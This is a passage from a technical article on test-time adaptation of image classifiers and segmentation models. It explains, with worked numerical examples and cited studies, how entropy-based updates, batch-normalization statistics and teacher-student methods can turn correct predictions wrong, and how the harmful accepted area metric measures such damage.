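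The step is also not small, even when the prediction is correct and needs no help. TPT restarts its optimizer, AdamW, for every image, and AdamW's first step uses little more than the sign of each gradient. Every prompt parameter therefore moves by about the same amount whether the model was almost undecided about the image or almost certain.

### Sharpening an average of augmented views

MEMO and TPT lower the entropy of an average over several views of an image, so the result depends on what the other views show. Write pⱼ(c) for the probability that view j gives to class c, and p̄(c) for the average over N views. Sukumar and Thayasiyam show that a descent step pushes the logit of class c in view j by an amount proportional to

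(1/N) Σ_c′ pⱼ(c) · pⱼ(c′) · log(p̄(c) / p̄(c′))

Each term compares two classes, and its sign depends only on which of the two the average favours. If the only classes are cat and dog, the update pushes a view that favours cat towards dog whenever the average favours dog.

Here is an example with five views of a cat. The method keeps the two views with the lowest entropy:

| View | Cat | Dog | Entropy | Kept? |
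|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 52% | 48% | 0.69 | No |
| Crop 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.33 | Yes |
| Crop 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.50 | Yes |
| Crop 3 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | No |
| Crop 4 | 65% | 35% | 0.65 | No |

The model correctly classifies the original image as cat by a narrow margin, and it classifies three of the five views as cat. But its predictions for the two confident crops average 15% cat and 85% dog, so lowering the entropy of that average raises the probability of dog further. Suppose the step changes the prompt so that the dog logit rises by 0.2 relative to the cat logit in every view. The entropy of the average falls from 0.42 to 0.38. With the new prompt, the model's prediction for the original image is 47% cat and 53% dog. TPT outputs this classification, so its answer changes from cat to dog.

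The filter is meant to prevent this by discarding crops that miss the object. But a crop can cover as little as 8% of the image, and one that contains only background can still get a confident prediction. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested how often entropy ranks a correct view of an image above an incorrect one. It did so 79% of the time across all images, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, on images where the averaged prediction was wrong although at least one view was right.

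On those difficult images, selecting views by entropy gave 20.2% accuracy, compared with 17.2% for random selection and 84.0% for an oracle that used the true labels. This shows that low entropy is a weak guide to which views to trust when the views disagree and their average is wrong. The experiment doesn't measure harmful flips, because CLIP had misclassified some of these images to begin with.

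In the same study, the gradient step lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A by 0.03 points, while view selection accounted for 18.94 points. But the 0.03 figure compares averaged predictions before and after the step. TPT's published version classifies the original image, so the other views can affect its answer only through the gradient step.

Combining predictions from several altered copies of an input can change the answer even without a gradient step. Test-time augmentation, an older technique, does this with a fixed model. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, found that it can make many correct predictions wrong even when overall accuracy improves. In the comparison of CLIP methods by Huang and colleagues, ZERO, which takes a vote among the confident predictions, raised accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% to 68.9% but lowered it on corrupted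 images from 25.5% to 23.0%.

Whether more views of an input help depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes on each. *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation* (2022) reports that any single alteration of a text introduced more errors than it corrected, but that averaging the predictions for four altered copies improved accuracy. The corrections overlapped between copies about twice as much as the new errors did (0.51 against 0.23), so averaging kept more of the corrections and cancelled more of the errors.

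Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image can't cancel an error that the copies share. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) tested standard flips, mild rotations and colour changes on medical images. With 50 altered copies, a small network's accuracy on slides of colorectal tissue fell from 88.1% to 59.6%, and accuracy kept falling as the number of copies grew. So at least 28.5% of the images went from right to wrong, about a third of those the network first classified correctly. The same problem arises when a language model trains on its own majority answer and most of its samples are wrong.

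### Normalizing with an unbalanced batch

Batch-normalization adaptation also takes no gradient step, but it changes the mean and standard deviation used to normalize each channel. For example, one channel might respond more strongly to dogs than to cats. In training data with equal numbers of each, its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2.2. The classifier predicts dog if the normalized value is positive and cat if it is negative.

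Now a batch arrives with nine dogs and one cat. Its mean is 5.6 and its standard deviation 1.43:

| Images | Channel value | With training statistics | With batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dogs | 5 | +0.45 (dog) | −0.42 (cat) |
| Three dogs | 6 | +0.91 (dog) | +0.28 (dog) |
| Three dogs | 7 | +1.36 (dog) | +0.98 (dog) |
| One cat | 2 | −0.91 (cat) | −2.52 (cat) |

The source model classifies all ten images correctly. After adaptation, it classifies three of the dogs as cats, although neither the images nor the learned weights have changed. The high mean came from the number of dogs in the batch, but the layer subtracted it as if it came from a shift in image conditions. In a batch with five dogs and five cats spread in the same way, the mean would be 4 and all ten predictions would stay correct.

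Schneider and colleagues' blending formula reduces this effect. With N = 16 and ten test images, the blended mean is 4.6, and the three dogs with a value of 5 are still classified correctly. But blending also removes part of the correction when the image conditions really have shifted.

Real networks normalize many channels in many layers. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) explain in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that a distortion in one layer carries through to the next. A stream sorted by class, like the class-ordered versions of the PACS image collection, produces unbalanced batches throughout.

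Small batches can be unrepresentative by chance too. On six corruptions from CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha found that accuracy with recomputed statistics rose from 82.3% with 32 images per batch to 83.6% with 512.

### Learning from confident errors

TENT and EATA also let one image change the parameters that classify other images. Both reinforce whatever the model already predicts, even when it is wrong. To limit the harm, EATA learns only from images with confident, low-entropy predictions. This works if those predictions are usually correct for the right reasons.

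In *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds. A model trained on such pictures can learn to use the background instead of the bird. For the combination of bird and background where the model did worst, accuracy was lowest in the quarter of images with the lowest entropy. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the model showed that it relied mainly on the bird when it was confident and correct, and more on the background when it was confident and wrong. TENT and EATA lowered accuracy on this combination of bird and background below the source model's.

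A small linear classifier shows how a confident error can spread. Its logit is the sum of a shape score and a background score, each with a weight of 1, and a positive total means "water bird":

- A land bird in front of water has a shape score of −1 and a background score of +3. The total is +2, so the model is 88% confident in the wrong answer.
- A water bird on land has a shape score of +3 and a background score of −2. The total is +1, so the model is right with 73% confidence.

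Entropy minimization on the first picture moves the weights in the direction of that picture's scores, because the predicted label is positive. A step of 0.2 lowers the shape weight to 0.8 and raises the background weight to 1.6. The model is now 98% confident in its wrong prediction on the first picture. On the second picture, the total falls to 2.4 − 3.2 = −0.8, so the model's correct prediction becomes wrong.

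An update on a correctly classified image can also turn another correct prediction wrong. Suppose reeds hide the shape of a water bird in front of water, so its shape score is 0 and its background score is +3. The model classifies it correctly because of the water. The same step raises the background weight to 1.6 and leaves the shape weight at 1. The total for the water bird on land becomes −0.2, so the model now misclassifies that bird.

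Lee and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers with two classes. They call an image harmful if learning from it brings the average logits of the two classes closer together. Whether an image is harmful depends on which features it strengthens, and neither its entropy nor the correctness of its label is enough to determine this.

Their method, DeYO, therefore adds a second filter. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them and measures how much the probability of the predicted class falls. Shuffling destroys an object's shape but preserves much of its colour and texture. If the probability barely changes, the prediction probably didn't depend on shape, and DeYO leaves the image out of the update.

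DeYO still learns from many errors. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) that only 60% to 70% of the images DeYO selects give beneficial updates. They measured this as the share of selected images whose predicted label was correct. On ImageNet-C, DeYO selected 13.7% of the images, and 9.2% of all images were both selected and correctly labelled, which is 67% of the selection. The same calculation gives 60% for EATA. On a set of coloured digits, it gives 77% for DeYO, which is above the range the paper quotes.

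These figures show how often the methods reinforce a wrong label, but not how often an update helps. Learning from a correct label can still harm other predictions, as in the example of the bird hidden by reeds. A direct measurement would apply the update from each selected image separately and count the predictions it flips in a fixed set of other images.

Nguyen and colleagues propose DualTTA, a method that lowers the entropy of predictions it classifies as likely to be correct and raises the entropy of those it classifies as likely to be wrong. On 50,000 images with impulse noise, 71% of the predictions in the first group were correct and 82% of those in the second were wrong. DualTTA would therefore have reinforced a wrong prediction for 29% of the first group.

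Their results also include a ResNet-50 with group normalization, which computes statistics from each image separately, so an unbalanced batch can't distort them. On foggy images, TENT reduced this network's accuracy from 34.0% to 1.3%, and DualTTA reduced it to 20.7%. As TENT's online updates to the parameters accumulated, they must have turned at least 96% of the network's correct predictions wrong.

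Severe corruption makes confident errors more common. In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between an image's features and the classifier's weights for each class. Misclassified images lay closer to the predicted class than to the true class, which is almost true by definition because the classifier picks the class whose weights best match the features. More informatively, the gap widened as noise or snow became more severe. The model's own predictions then become less reliable as training labels.

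The errors can also concentrate on a few classes. Kang and Guo found that noise makes CLIP's features for different images more alike. Gaussian noise raised the average cosine similarity between features of CIFAR-10 images from 0.79 to 0.92, where 1 means that the features point the same way. CLIP then favours the same few classes for many images, and entropy minimization reinforces this bias. For the corruptions where this led to collapse, TENT gave the same label to 80% of the images on average.

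Kang and Guo prove that if a model predicts the same class for every image in a batch, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−L), where L is the mean entropy. When L = 0.1, this average is at least 90%. But once every image has the same label, more confidence in that label doesn't change any predictions. The harmful flips happen earlier, while the model still narrowly ranks the correct class first for some images, and the proof doesn't cover that stage.

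TENT raised CLIP's average accuracy across all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C from 61.2% to 62.0%, but lowered its accuracy on the noise corruptions from 44.7% to 24.0%. At least 46% of CLIP's correct predictions on noisy images must therefore have become wrong.

### When breakage outweighs repair

Whether an update raises or lowers accuracy also depends on how many correct predictions there are to lose. Let a be the source model's accuracy. Let b be the repair rate, the share of wrong predictions that the update corrects, and h the breakage rate, the share of correct predictions that it turns wrong. Then

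change in accuracy = (1 − a) · b − a · h

and adaptation lowers accuracy when a · h is greater than (1 − a) · b. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, b was 50/200, or 25%, and h was 40/800, or 5%. With the same two rates, the result changes with the source model's accuracy:

| Source accuracy | Wrong predictions corrected | Correct predictions broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% of all inputs | 2.5% | +10.0 points |
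| 80% | 5.0% | 4.0% | +1.0 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 4.5% | −2.0 |
| 95% | 1.25% | 4.75% | −3.5 |

An update leaves accuracy unchanged on average when the model's accuracy before the update is a = b/(b + h), where b is the probability that the update corrects a wrong prediction and h is the probability that it turns a correct prediction wrong. If b is five times h, the break-even accuracy is 83%, so the update does net harm to a model that is right 90% of the time.

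The CIFAR-10-C study by Guha Majumdar and Saha fits this pattern. It tested 75 conditions, each a single corruption at one severity, and each method lost accuracy in six or seven of them. These included the three mildest levels of brightness and the mildest level each of fog, contrast and defocus blur, where the source model was already at least 90% accurate. The gains were largest where the source model was least accurate. On the most severe impulse noise, for example, TENT raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%.

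The condition for a loss is an identity, so no experiment could contradict it. What the data can test is whether fixed repair and breakage rates would explain the results. A repair rate of 64% and a breakage rate of 5%, chosen to fit TENT's average results, come within 0.4 points of its gain at every severity:

| Severity | Source accuracy | TENT's accuracy | Actual gain | Gain with b = 64%, h = 5% |
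|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.9% | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 81.3% | 89.1% | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 74.9% | 87.6% | 12.6 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 67.6% | 84.8% | 17.2 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 56.5% | 81.4% | 24.9 | 25.0 |

With these rates, TENT would start to lose accuracy once the source model was about 93% accurate, which is consistent with where the losses occurred. But the rates were not measured, and rates that vary with severity could produce the same gains.

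Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that when predictions are already accurate and confident, sharpening them can help only a little and may overshoot. But sharpening a prediction's own logits can't change its top class, so overshooting would have to turn predictions wrong through shared parameters. Their results also suggest that the normalization statistics are the larger cause. On the mildest brightness change, recomputing the statistics alone lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, while TENT lowered it by 1.14.

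The losses cover 8% to 9.3% of the conditions, but adaptation also harms some images in conditions that count as improvements. With the fitted rates, TENT would turn correct predictions wrong on about 4% of all images at the mildest severity and about 3% at the most severe, mostly in those improved conditions.

The 75 conditions are also not independent, because they reuse the same 10,000 photographs and include five strengths of each corruption. The study's significance test treats them as independent, so its p-values, all below 10⁻¹², overstate how certain the average gains are.

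## Measuring harm in the edits a segmentation model keeps

An update to a segmentation model can repair part of its mask (the labels it gives an image) and damage another part, and a single score for the whole mask combines both effects. In the cardiac study described earlier, Wang and colleagues introduced harmful accepted area (HA), which measures only the damage. An edit is "accepted" if the system outputs it.

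### Why overlap scores miss local damage

Large structures dominate the Dice score. If an update deletes a small lesion that makes up 2% of the correct mask, an otherwise perfect mask still has a Dice score of 0.99. *Every Component Counts* (2024) illustrates this with three spheres of different sizes. Gradually eroding only the smallest sphere barely changed the overall Dice score, but it lowered the average of the three spheres' separate Dice scores to about two thirds.

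*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists small structures and boundaries among the weak points of both Dice and IoU. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends adding a boundary measure when structures are small and the reference labels are noisy. Dice, IoU and boundary measures all compare one mask with the reference mask. To calculate HA, an evaluator also compares the adapted mask with the source model's mask, which shows which pixels the update changed.

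### How to calculate HA

The calculation needs the source mask, the mask that the system outputs, and the correct labels:

1. Mark every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) where the source mask and the output mask differ. Together these voxels are the edited area, D.
2. Group the marked voxels into connected regions. Two voxels are connected if they share a face.
3. Set aside regions below a minimum size. Wang and colleagues used 16 voxels for medical scans and 200 pixels for driving scenes.
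4. Compare the two masks' error rates within each remaining region. The region is harmful if the output mask has the higher error rate.
5. Divide the total size of the harmful regions by the size of the whole edited area:

HA = (sum of |Rⱼ| over harmful regions Rⱼ) / |D|

The small fragments from step 3 still count towards |D|. If the two masks are identical, HA is zero by definition.

For medical scans, Wang and colleagues first reduced every mask to two labels, foreground and background. With only two labels, every voxel the update changes goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The error rate in a region of changed voxels therefore rises exactly when more than half of them were right before the update.

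Suppose an update changes 400 voxels, which form three regions and six fragments of five voxels each:

| Part of the edit | Voxels | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 200 | 120 | 80 | Harmful |
| Region B | 120 | 20 | 100 | Beneficial |
| Region C | 50 | 30 | 20 | Harmful |
| Six fragments | 30 | 10 | 20 | Not scored |
| Total | 400 | 180 | 220 | |

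Regions A and C are harmful, so HA is (200 + 50)/400 = 62.5%. But the update turned only 180 of the 400 edited voxels (45%) from right to wrong, and it corrected the other 220. HA is higher than 45% because it counts every edited voxel in a harmful region, including those the update corrected.

HA still gives a lower bound on how many voxels went from right to wrong. More than half the voxels in every harmful region did, so an HA of 62.5% means that more than 31% of the edited voxels went from right to wrong. But even when HA is zero, up to half the voxels in every scored region could have gone wrong, along with every voxel in the fragments.

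Applying the negative flip rate of Yan and colleagues to voxels would give a much smaller number, because its denominator also includes the voxels the update didn't change. In a scan of a million voxels, the 180 newly wrong ones would give a rate of 0.018%.

With more than two labels, a region can count as harmful even if most of it was already wrong before the update. In a 1,000-pixel region of a driving scene, 300 pixels might go from right to wrong, 100 from wrong to right, and 600 from one wrong label to another. The error rate rises from 70% to 90%, so all 1,000 pixels count as harmful. Reducing the medical masks to two labels avoids this but hides some errors. If an update relabels part of one heart structure as another, both labels are foreground, so the change doesn't count as an edit.

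### The cardiac result

Wang and colleagues tested adaptation on M&Ms, a benchmark of cardiac MRI scans from several hospitals and scanner vendors. The source model was nnU-Net, a widely used medical segmentation network. The 230 test cases came from a vendor not represented in the model's training data. For each case, the system took four gradient steps and then reset.

The researchers call this update EATA, but its entropy filter never removed a slice, and its penalty for moving away from the source model weighted every parameter equally. In effect, the update was TENT's gradient step with a pull back towards the source model.

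The mean Dice score was 0.849 before and after adaptation. The mean change was +0.00006, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.0012 to +0.0014. But Dice fell in 135 of the 230 cases (58.7%), by an average of 0.005, and rose in the other 95 (41.3%), by an average of 0.007. The gains and losses almost exactly cancel:

0.413 × 0.007 − 0.587 × 0.005 ≈ 0

A loss of 0.005 is small, and the 58.7% includes every fall in Dice, however slight. The result is strong evidence that harm can be frequent even when the average barely changes, but not that the harm was severe.

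The cases are probably not independent either. According to *Semi-supervised Meta-learning with Disentanglement for Domain-generalised Medical Image Segmentation* (2021), M&Ms has 125 patients from this vendor, each with labelled images at two points in the heartbeat. Those 250 scans match the 230 test cases plus the 20 that Wang and colleagues set aside for calibration. The 95% interval for the share that got worse would be 52% to 65% if the 230 cases were independent, and 50% to 67% if both scans of a patient always had the same outcome.

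### Cases harmed and area harmed

The 58.7% is a share of cases, while HA is a share of the edited area within a case, which Wang and colleagues then average over cases. On the cardiac scans, mean HA after four steps was 0.177. The two measures can rank benchmarks differently, as results from the same study show:

| Benchmark | Mean change in Dice or mIoU | Cases that got worse | Average loss in those cases | Mean HA |
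|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac MRI, 4 steps | +0.000 | 58.7% | 0.005 | 0.177 |
| Prostate MRI, 4 steps | +0.009 | 48.4% | about 0.03 | 0.262 |
| Driving in fog, 8 steps | +0.012 | 48.0% | 0.034 | 0.445 |
| Driving in rain, 8 steps | +0.023 | 31.0% | 0.031 | 0.448 |
| Driving in snow, 8 steps | +0.018 | 39.0% | 0.033 | 0.455 |
| Driving at night, 8 steps | −0.012 | 57.5% | 0.042 | 0.501 |

The cardiac scans have the highest share of cases that got worse, but the smallest losses and the lowest HA. The driving results come from a different network, SegFormer, which TENT adapted with a higher learning rate. In rain, 69% of the images improved overall after adaptation, yet harmful regions made up 45% of the edited area in the average image.

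A case's Dice score can also fall while its HA is zero. When Wang and colleagues repeated the cardiac run, only 86 cases contained a harmful region after four steps, so at least 49 of the 135 cases with a lower Dice score had an HA of zero. These losses may have come from small fragments or from swaps between heart structures, both of which affect Dice but not HA.

In one cardiac slice chosen as an illustration, adaptation raised Dice from 0.55 to 0.56 while HA was 0.90. The update had enlarged the predicted right ventricle, although the correct mask has none. The reported Dice score is an average over heart structures, and false positives for a structure absent from the correct mask don't change it.

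The two kinds of harm differ widely, as Wang and colleagues showed by using the correct labels to choose which 100 of 230 cases to adapt. Choosing cases by their true change in Dice gave a mean HA of 0.022, about nine times the 0.002 from choosing by HA itself.

*Exact Dice Degradation Envelopes for Label-Free Segmentation Update Selection* (Verma, 2026) sets a threshold of one Dice point (0.01) to avoid counting trivial losses. Verma trained a small network to find polyps in colonoscopy images from the ClinicDB collection, then updated it with one entropy-lowering step on each test image. The tests included clean images and versions with altered brightness, contrast, noise or blur.

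Mean Dice rose by 2.5 points, but it fell by more than one point in 507 of 2,418 evaluations (21%). On Kvasir-SEG, a polyp dataset not used in training, the mean also rose by 2.5 points, and Dice fell by more than one point in 2,224 of 15,000 evaluations (15%). For a network that finds buildings in aerial photographs, the mean rose by 1.6 points and Dice fell by more than one point in none of the 390 evaluations. These totals count the same images several times, under different alterations and with three separately trained networks, so they represent far fewer independent cases, and the building test used only ten photographs.

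### Why HA can fall and then rise

The adaptation budget is the number of update steps the system takes on each case. More steps might seem certain to do more harm, but on the cardiac scans HA fell until the third step and then rose:

| Steps | Mean Dice | Mean HA | Cases with a scored region | Mean HA in those cases | Edited share of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8506 | 0.186 | 167 | 0.256 | 0.054% |
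| 2 | 0.8504 | 0.164 | 144 | 0.263 | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.8497 | 0.129 | 101 | 0.294 | 0.032% |
| 4 | 0.8490 | 0.177 | 132 | 0.308 | 0.033% |

Wang and colleagues point out that HA is a fraction, and that extra steps can enlarge both the edited area and the harmful part of it. HA falls if the edited area grows proportionally faster than the harmful part. This doesn't explain the cardiac dip, because the edited area shrank over the first three steps.

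Mean HA dipped because fewer cases had a region large enough to score, even though HA in the scored cases rose at every step. Mean HA over all cases is the share of cases with a scored region multiplied by the mean HA in those cases. This is 167/230 × 0.256 = 0.186 after one step and 101/230 × 0.294 = 0.129 after three steps.

The other 129 cases did change. All 920 combinations of case and step had an edit, but only 544 had a scored region, and 376 had only fragments of fewer than 16 voxels. Three steps gave the lowest HA largely because more than half of the edits had become too small to score. The rise within the scored cases also calls for some caution, because the set of scored cases changed from step to step.

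In the repeated run, Wang and colleagues also set the minimum at 8, 32 and 64 voxels. HA was lowest after three steps each time, so the choice of 16 voxels didn't cause the dip.

On 93 prostate scans, HA followed a similar course, at 0.242, 0.211, 0.171 and 0.262. Here the edited area stayed almost constant, and HA also fell among the scored cases alone, from 0.292 after one step to 0.231 after three. So the update's edits became less harmful for a while, although the number of scored cases also fell slightly.

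Other settings show no such dip. On driving scenes in rain, HA rose at every step, from 0.264 after the first to 0.448 after the eighth, while mIoU improved until the seventh. Wang and colleagues also tried two other adaptation methods on the cardiac and prostate scans, one of them at two learning rates. HA rose from the first step onwards in five of the six combinations of scan type, method and learning rate.

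### Why the best budget did not carry over

A developer has to choose the step budget before deployment, using labelled calibration cases. On the 20 cardiac calibration cases, mean HA was 0.084, 0.046, 0.070 and 0.221 for one to four steps, so two steps looked best. On the 230 test cases, three steps were best, with an HA of 0.129, compared with 0.164 for two. For the prostate scans, one step was best on the 23 calibration cases, but three were again best on the test cases, with an HA of 0.171, compared with 0.242 for one.

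Wang and colleagues resampled the calibration and test cases 5,000 times. The best budgets for the two sets matched in 0.3% of the cardiac resamples and 7.1% of the prostate ones.

The small calibration sets are one likely reason. Each of the 20 cases makes up 5% of the weight in the mean, so if HA in one case rises from 0 to 0.5, the mean rises by 0.025, which is more than the 0.024 gap between two and three steps. Such jumps can happen easily, because a harmful region that grows from 15 voxels to 16 adds its whole area to the score at once.

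Choosing a budget in advance did work elsewhere. For driving in rain, one step was best on both the 400 calibration images and the test images in every resample. The best budget was easy to identify because HA rose steeply after the first step. On Prostate158, another prostate benchmark, 32 calibration cases were enough to identify three steps as the best budget. But a budget sets the same number of steps for every case, so even a well-chosen one can't separate the cases that adaptation helps from those it harms.

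### Checking HA against boundary distance

HA is a new measure, so Wang and colleagues compared it with HD95, an established measure of boundary error for which lower values are better. The Hausdorff distance is the furthest that any point on one mask's boundary lies from the other mask's boundary. HD95 uses the 95th percentile of these distances instead of the maximum, so a few stray voxels don't determine the result.

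On 34 difficult prostate scans, HA after four steps had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the HD95 of the adapted mask. This is weak evidence that HA captures harm from the update, because a difficult scan may have both a poor boundary and many bad edits. HA's correlation with the change in HD95, a more direct test, was only 0.37. Mean HD95 improved by 13 mm over the same scans, so averaging a boundary measure can hide harm, as averaging Dice can.

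On the 230 cardiac cases, the correlation between HA and the change in HD95 was 0.34. Most cases could contribute little to it, since HA was zero in 144 cases and HD95 stayed the same in 173. Among the 30 cases where HA was above zero and HD95 changed, the correlation was 0.78. The two measures are related, but neither can replace the other, because HD95 stayed the same in 56 cases with a harmful region and changed in 27 cases where HA was zero.

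In *HD-TTA*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) also argue that Dice hides harm, such as a tumour mask that spreads into healthy brain tissue. They report HD95 and precision, the share of voxels labelled as tumour that really are tumour. Their system normally adapts only uncertain cases. When they made it adapt every case in a set of children's brain tumour scans, precision rose from 86.3% to 90.2%, but Dice fell from 87.3% to 85.4% and HD95 worsened from 5.4 to 6.2 mm. Judged by precision alone, the update would have looked like an improvement, but it had deleted real tumour along with the false positives.

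### How HA can mislead

The easiest way to get an HA of zero is to return the source mask. A system that never adapts has a perfect score, even if adaptation would have helped most cases. On the prostate scans, ranking methods by HA alone would put the unadapted model first:

| Method | Mean Dice | Mean HA |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.738 | 0 |
| CoTTA, reset after each case | 0.732 | 0.122 |
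| Three steps | 0.751 | 0.171 |
| One step | 0.752 | 0.242 |
| Four steps | 0.746 | 0.262 |
| MEMO | 0.740 | 0.278 |

One step of adaptation raised Dice by 0.014, but its HA was twice that of CoTTA, which left Dice below the source model's. The same problem affects any system that adapts selectively. Wang and colleagues' router returns the source mask for cases it classes as risky. It had an HA of 0.013 on the cardiac scans, but it returned the source mask for 57% of them.

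HA also misses scattered edits. When Wang and colleagues replaced nnU-Net with a transformer, 83% of the changed voxels were isolated in cases where the source model was moderately accurate. The largest edited region in those cases averaged 3.5 voxels, compared with 345 for nnU-Net in the same accuracy range. Mean HA for the transformer never exceeded 0.0053, yet four steps lowered its mean Dice by 0.0005, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. For nnU-Net, HA after four steps was 0.196 with a minimum region size of 8 voxels and 0.130 with a minimum of 64. Raising the minimum can never increase HA, because it can only remove regions from the harmful area and doesn't change the edited area.

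A large beneficial edit can lower HA without reducing the harm. In the worked example, 250 of the 400 edited voxels lay in harmful regions. If the update had made the same harmful edits and also corrected another 600 voxels elsewhere, HA would fall from 62.5% to 25%, with the same damage to the mask. Rejecting beneficial edits can raise HA, which makes it difficult to certify a limit on HA directly.

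Averaging HA over cases gives each scan equal weight, regardless of the size of its edit. Suppose an update changes 20 voxels in one scan, all in harmful regions, and 20,000 voxels in a second scan, 2,000 of them in harmful regions. The HA values are 1 and 0.1, so their mean is 0.55. Dividing the total harmful area by the total edited area would instead give about 0.1, but a few scans with very large edits could then determine the result.

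Small edits also make HA unstable. In one cardiac case, the update changed only 86 voxels. HA after two steps was 0.279 in one run and zero in an otherwise identical run, where the only scored region had dropped below 16 voxels. Over all 230 cases, such differences changed the mean HA by about 0.002.

### What to report beside HA

Mean Dice or mIoU shows whether a low HA came with a loss of accuracy. The share of cases rolled back shows how much of the low HA came from not adapting. Edit coverage, the edited area as a share of the whole scan, shows how much of the scan the HA applies to. After four steps, the cardiac edits covered about one voxel in 3,000 and the prostate edits about one in 180, so the same HA would mean far more damage on the prostate scans. Because fragments score zero, the report should also include the number of cases with a scored region.

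An evaluator can capture the harm that HA misses by reporting the shares of cases helped and hurt, with the average gain among the first and the average loss among the second. The evaluator can then count these cases before and after adding a rule for rolling updates back, to see whether the rule removed mostly harm or mostly benefit. *Metrics reloaded* recommends confidence intervals for every metric when the test set is small.

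Wang and colleagues also report beneficial area, the share of the edited area in regions whose error fell. The ratio of beneficial to harmful area doesn't depend on the size of the edit, so it is a fairer way to compare systems that change different amounts. On the cardiac scans, the ratio was 1.26, 1.37, 1.23 and 0.84 for one, two, three and four steps. Two steps is best by this ratio, three by HA and one by mean Dice.

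Verma recommends that anyone who uses rollback to guarantee a limit on harm also report how often meaningful changes survive. In one of Verma's tests, a rule that allowed no loss above one point rejected every TENT-style update, although the updates would have raised mean Dice on ClinicDB by 10.5 points.

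## Harm that a retained update does to later inputs

In online adaptation, each update stays in the model, so an update that improves the prediction for one input can harm the prediction for the next. Wang and colleagues reset their segmentation model after every scan, so an update could damage only the mask of the scan it came from.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, measured how keeping an update affects accuracy on the current batch and the next one. They compared two copies of an image classifier, one that kept the update and one that undid it, and then gave both identical inputs, labels and updates. The updates used a few correct labels, which ordinary test-time adaptation doesn't have. Keeping the update raised accuracy on the current batch by 0.23 points but lowered it on the next batch by 0.20. Comparing accuracy before and after the update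 on the current batch alone would have missed this loss, which cancelled most of the gain.

### Three ways to compare

An evaluator can make three comparisons in a stream, and each isolates a different effect:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Source model against adapted model | The input | Harm from all updates so far |
| Model just before against just after one update | The inputs and all earlier updates | The immediate effect of that update |
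| A copy that keeps an update against a copy that discards it | The starting model | What keeping the update does to later predictions |

The before-and-after comparison needs a fixed set of inputs. If the evaluator scored batch 100 before an update and batch 101 after it, accuracy might fall just because batch 101 was harder. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) avoids this by measuring accuracy on the same validation images from the initial domain after each adaptation step. *AcTTA* (2026) argues that loss of performance on the original kind of data should be a primary diagnostic for adaptation methods. Even on a fixed set, accuracy can hide harmful flips because corrected predictions offset them.

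Researchers can also compare the copy that kept the update with the copy that discarded it while both continue to adapt. A later update may repair the damage or add to it. If the model writes the text it learns from, the kept update also changes its future training data.

The number of updates does not fully describe a model's history. In *Beyond Update Counts*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that two systems can each make two updates in a run, while one answers after the first and the other after the second. They also tested 24 schedules that gave a language model the same number of updates but spread them differently over its layers. Accuracy at finding one item in a long text ranged from 19.7% to 34.2% across these schedules.

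### Lost source knowledge in image streams

Sójka and colleagues compared adapted models with the source model throughout long image streams. They studied CoTTA and three related methods, AdaContrast, RoTTA and PETAL, which keep two copies of the classifier, a teacher and a student. The student takes gradient steps that use the teacher's output as a target, and the teacher's weights follow a moving average of the student's:

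teacherₙ = β · teacherₙ₋₁ + (1 − β) · studentₙ

With a typical β of 0.999, the teacher moves 0.1% of the way towards the student at each step. This smooths out noise from single updates. But if the student keeps learning the same mistake, the teacher gradually acquires it too, and its output then reinforces the mistake in the student.

Sójka and colleagues set β to 1, which keeps the teacher's weights at their source values. The student still adapts, and the system outputs the student's predictions. The student can learn from a fixed teacher because each copy gets a different altered version of the image. The teacher still makes errors, but the student's errors can no longer make it worse.

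Part of their explanation is that the source weights' share of the moving average is βⁿ after n updates, which falls to 0.7% after 5,000. The teacher drifts because the student's errors enter the average and nothing pulls the average back towards the source. The shrinking share doesn't show drift on its own, since the student also starts from the source weights and the teacher would stay there if the student never changed.

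To check whether errors accumulate, the researchers calculated each batch's negative flip rate as a share of all inputs. The rate rose along the stream in most experiments with moving teachers, but showed no upward trend on any benchmark with fixed teachers. Most streams repeat the same images 20 times, so harder images can't explain a rise from one repetition to the next.

The paper plots these rates as curves without stating their values, but any fall below the source model's accuracy gives a lower bound:

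| Method and repeated stream | Batch size | Source accuracy | With moving teacher | With fixed teacher | Least possible flip rate, moving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 56.5% | 23.8% | 69.7% | 32.7% |
| AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | 10 | 18.0% | 2.3% | 39.5% | 15.7% |
| RoTTA, ImageNet-C | 64 | 18.0% | 13.2% | 32.9% | 4.8% |
| CoTTA, ImageNet-C | 64 | 18.0% | 52.8% | 35.4% | 0% |

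In the last row, CoTTA's accuracy was nearly three times the source model's, so the averages show no harm. Yet its negative flip rate rose steadily over the repetitions, while the rate with a fixed teacher stayed constant. Sójka and colleagues suspect that CoTTA would eventually collapse on a long enough stream. A slower-moving teacher beat the fixed one over 20 repetitions but ended up below it in a run of 100.

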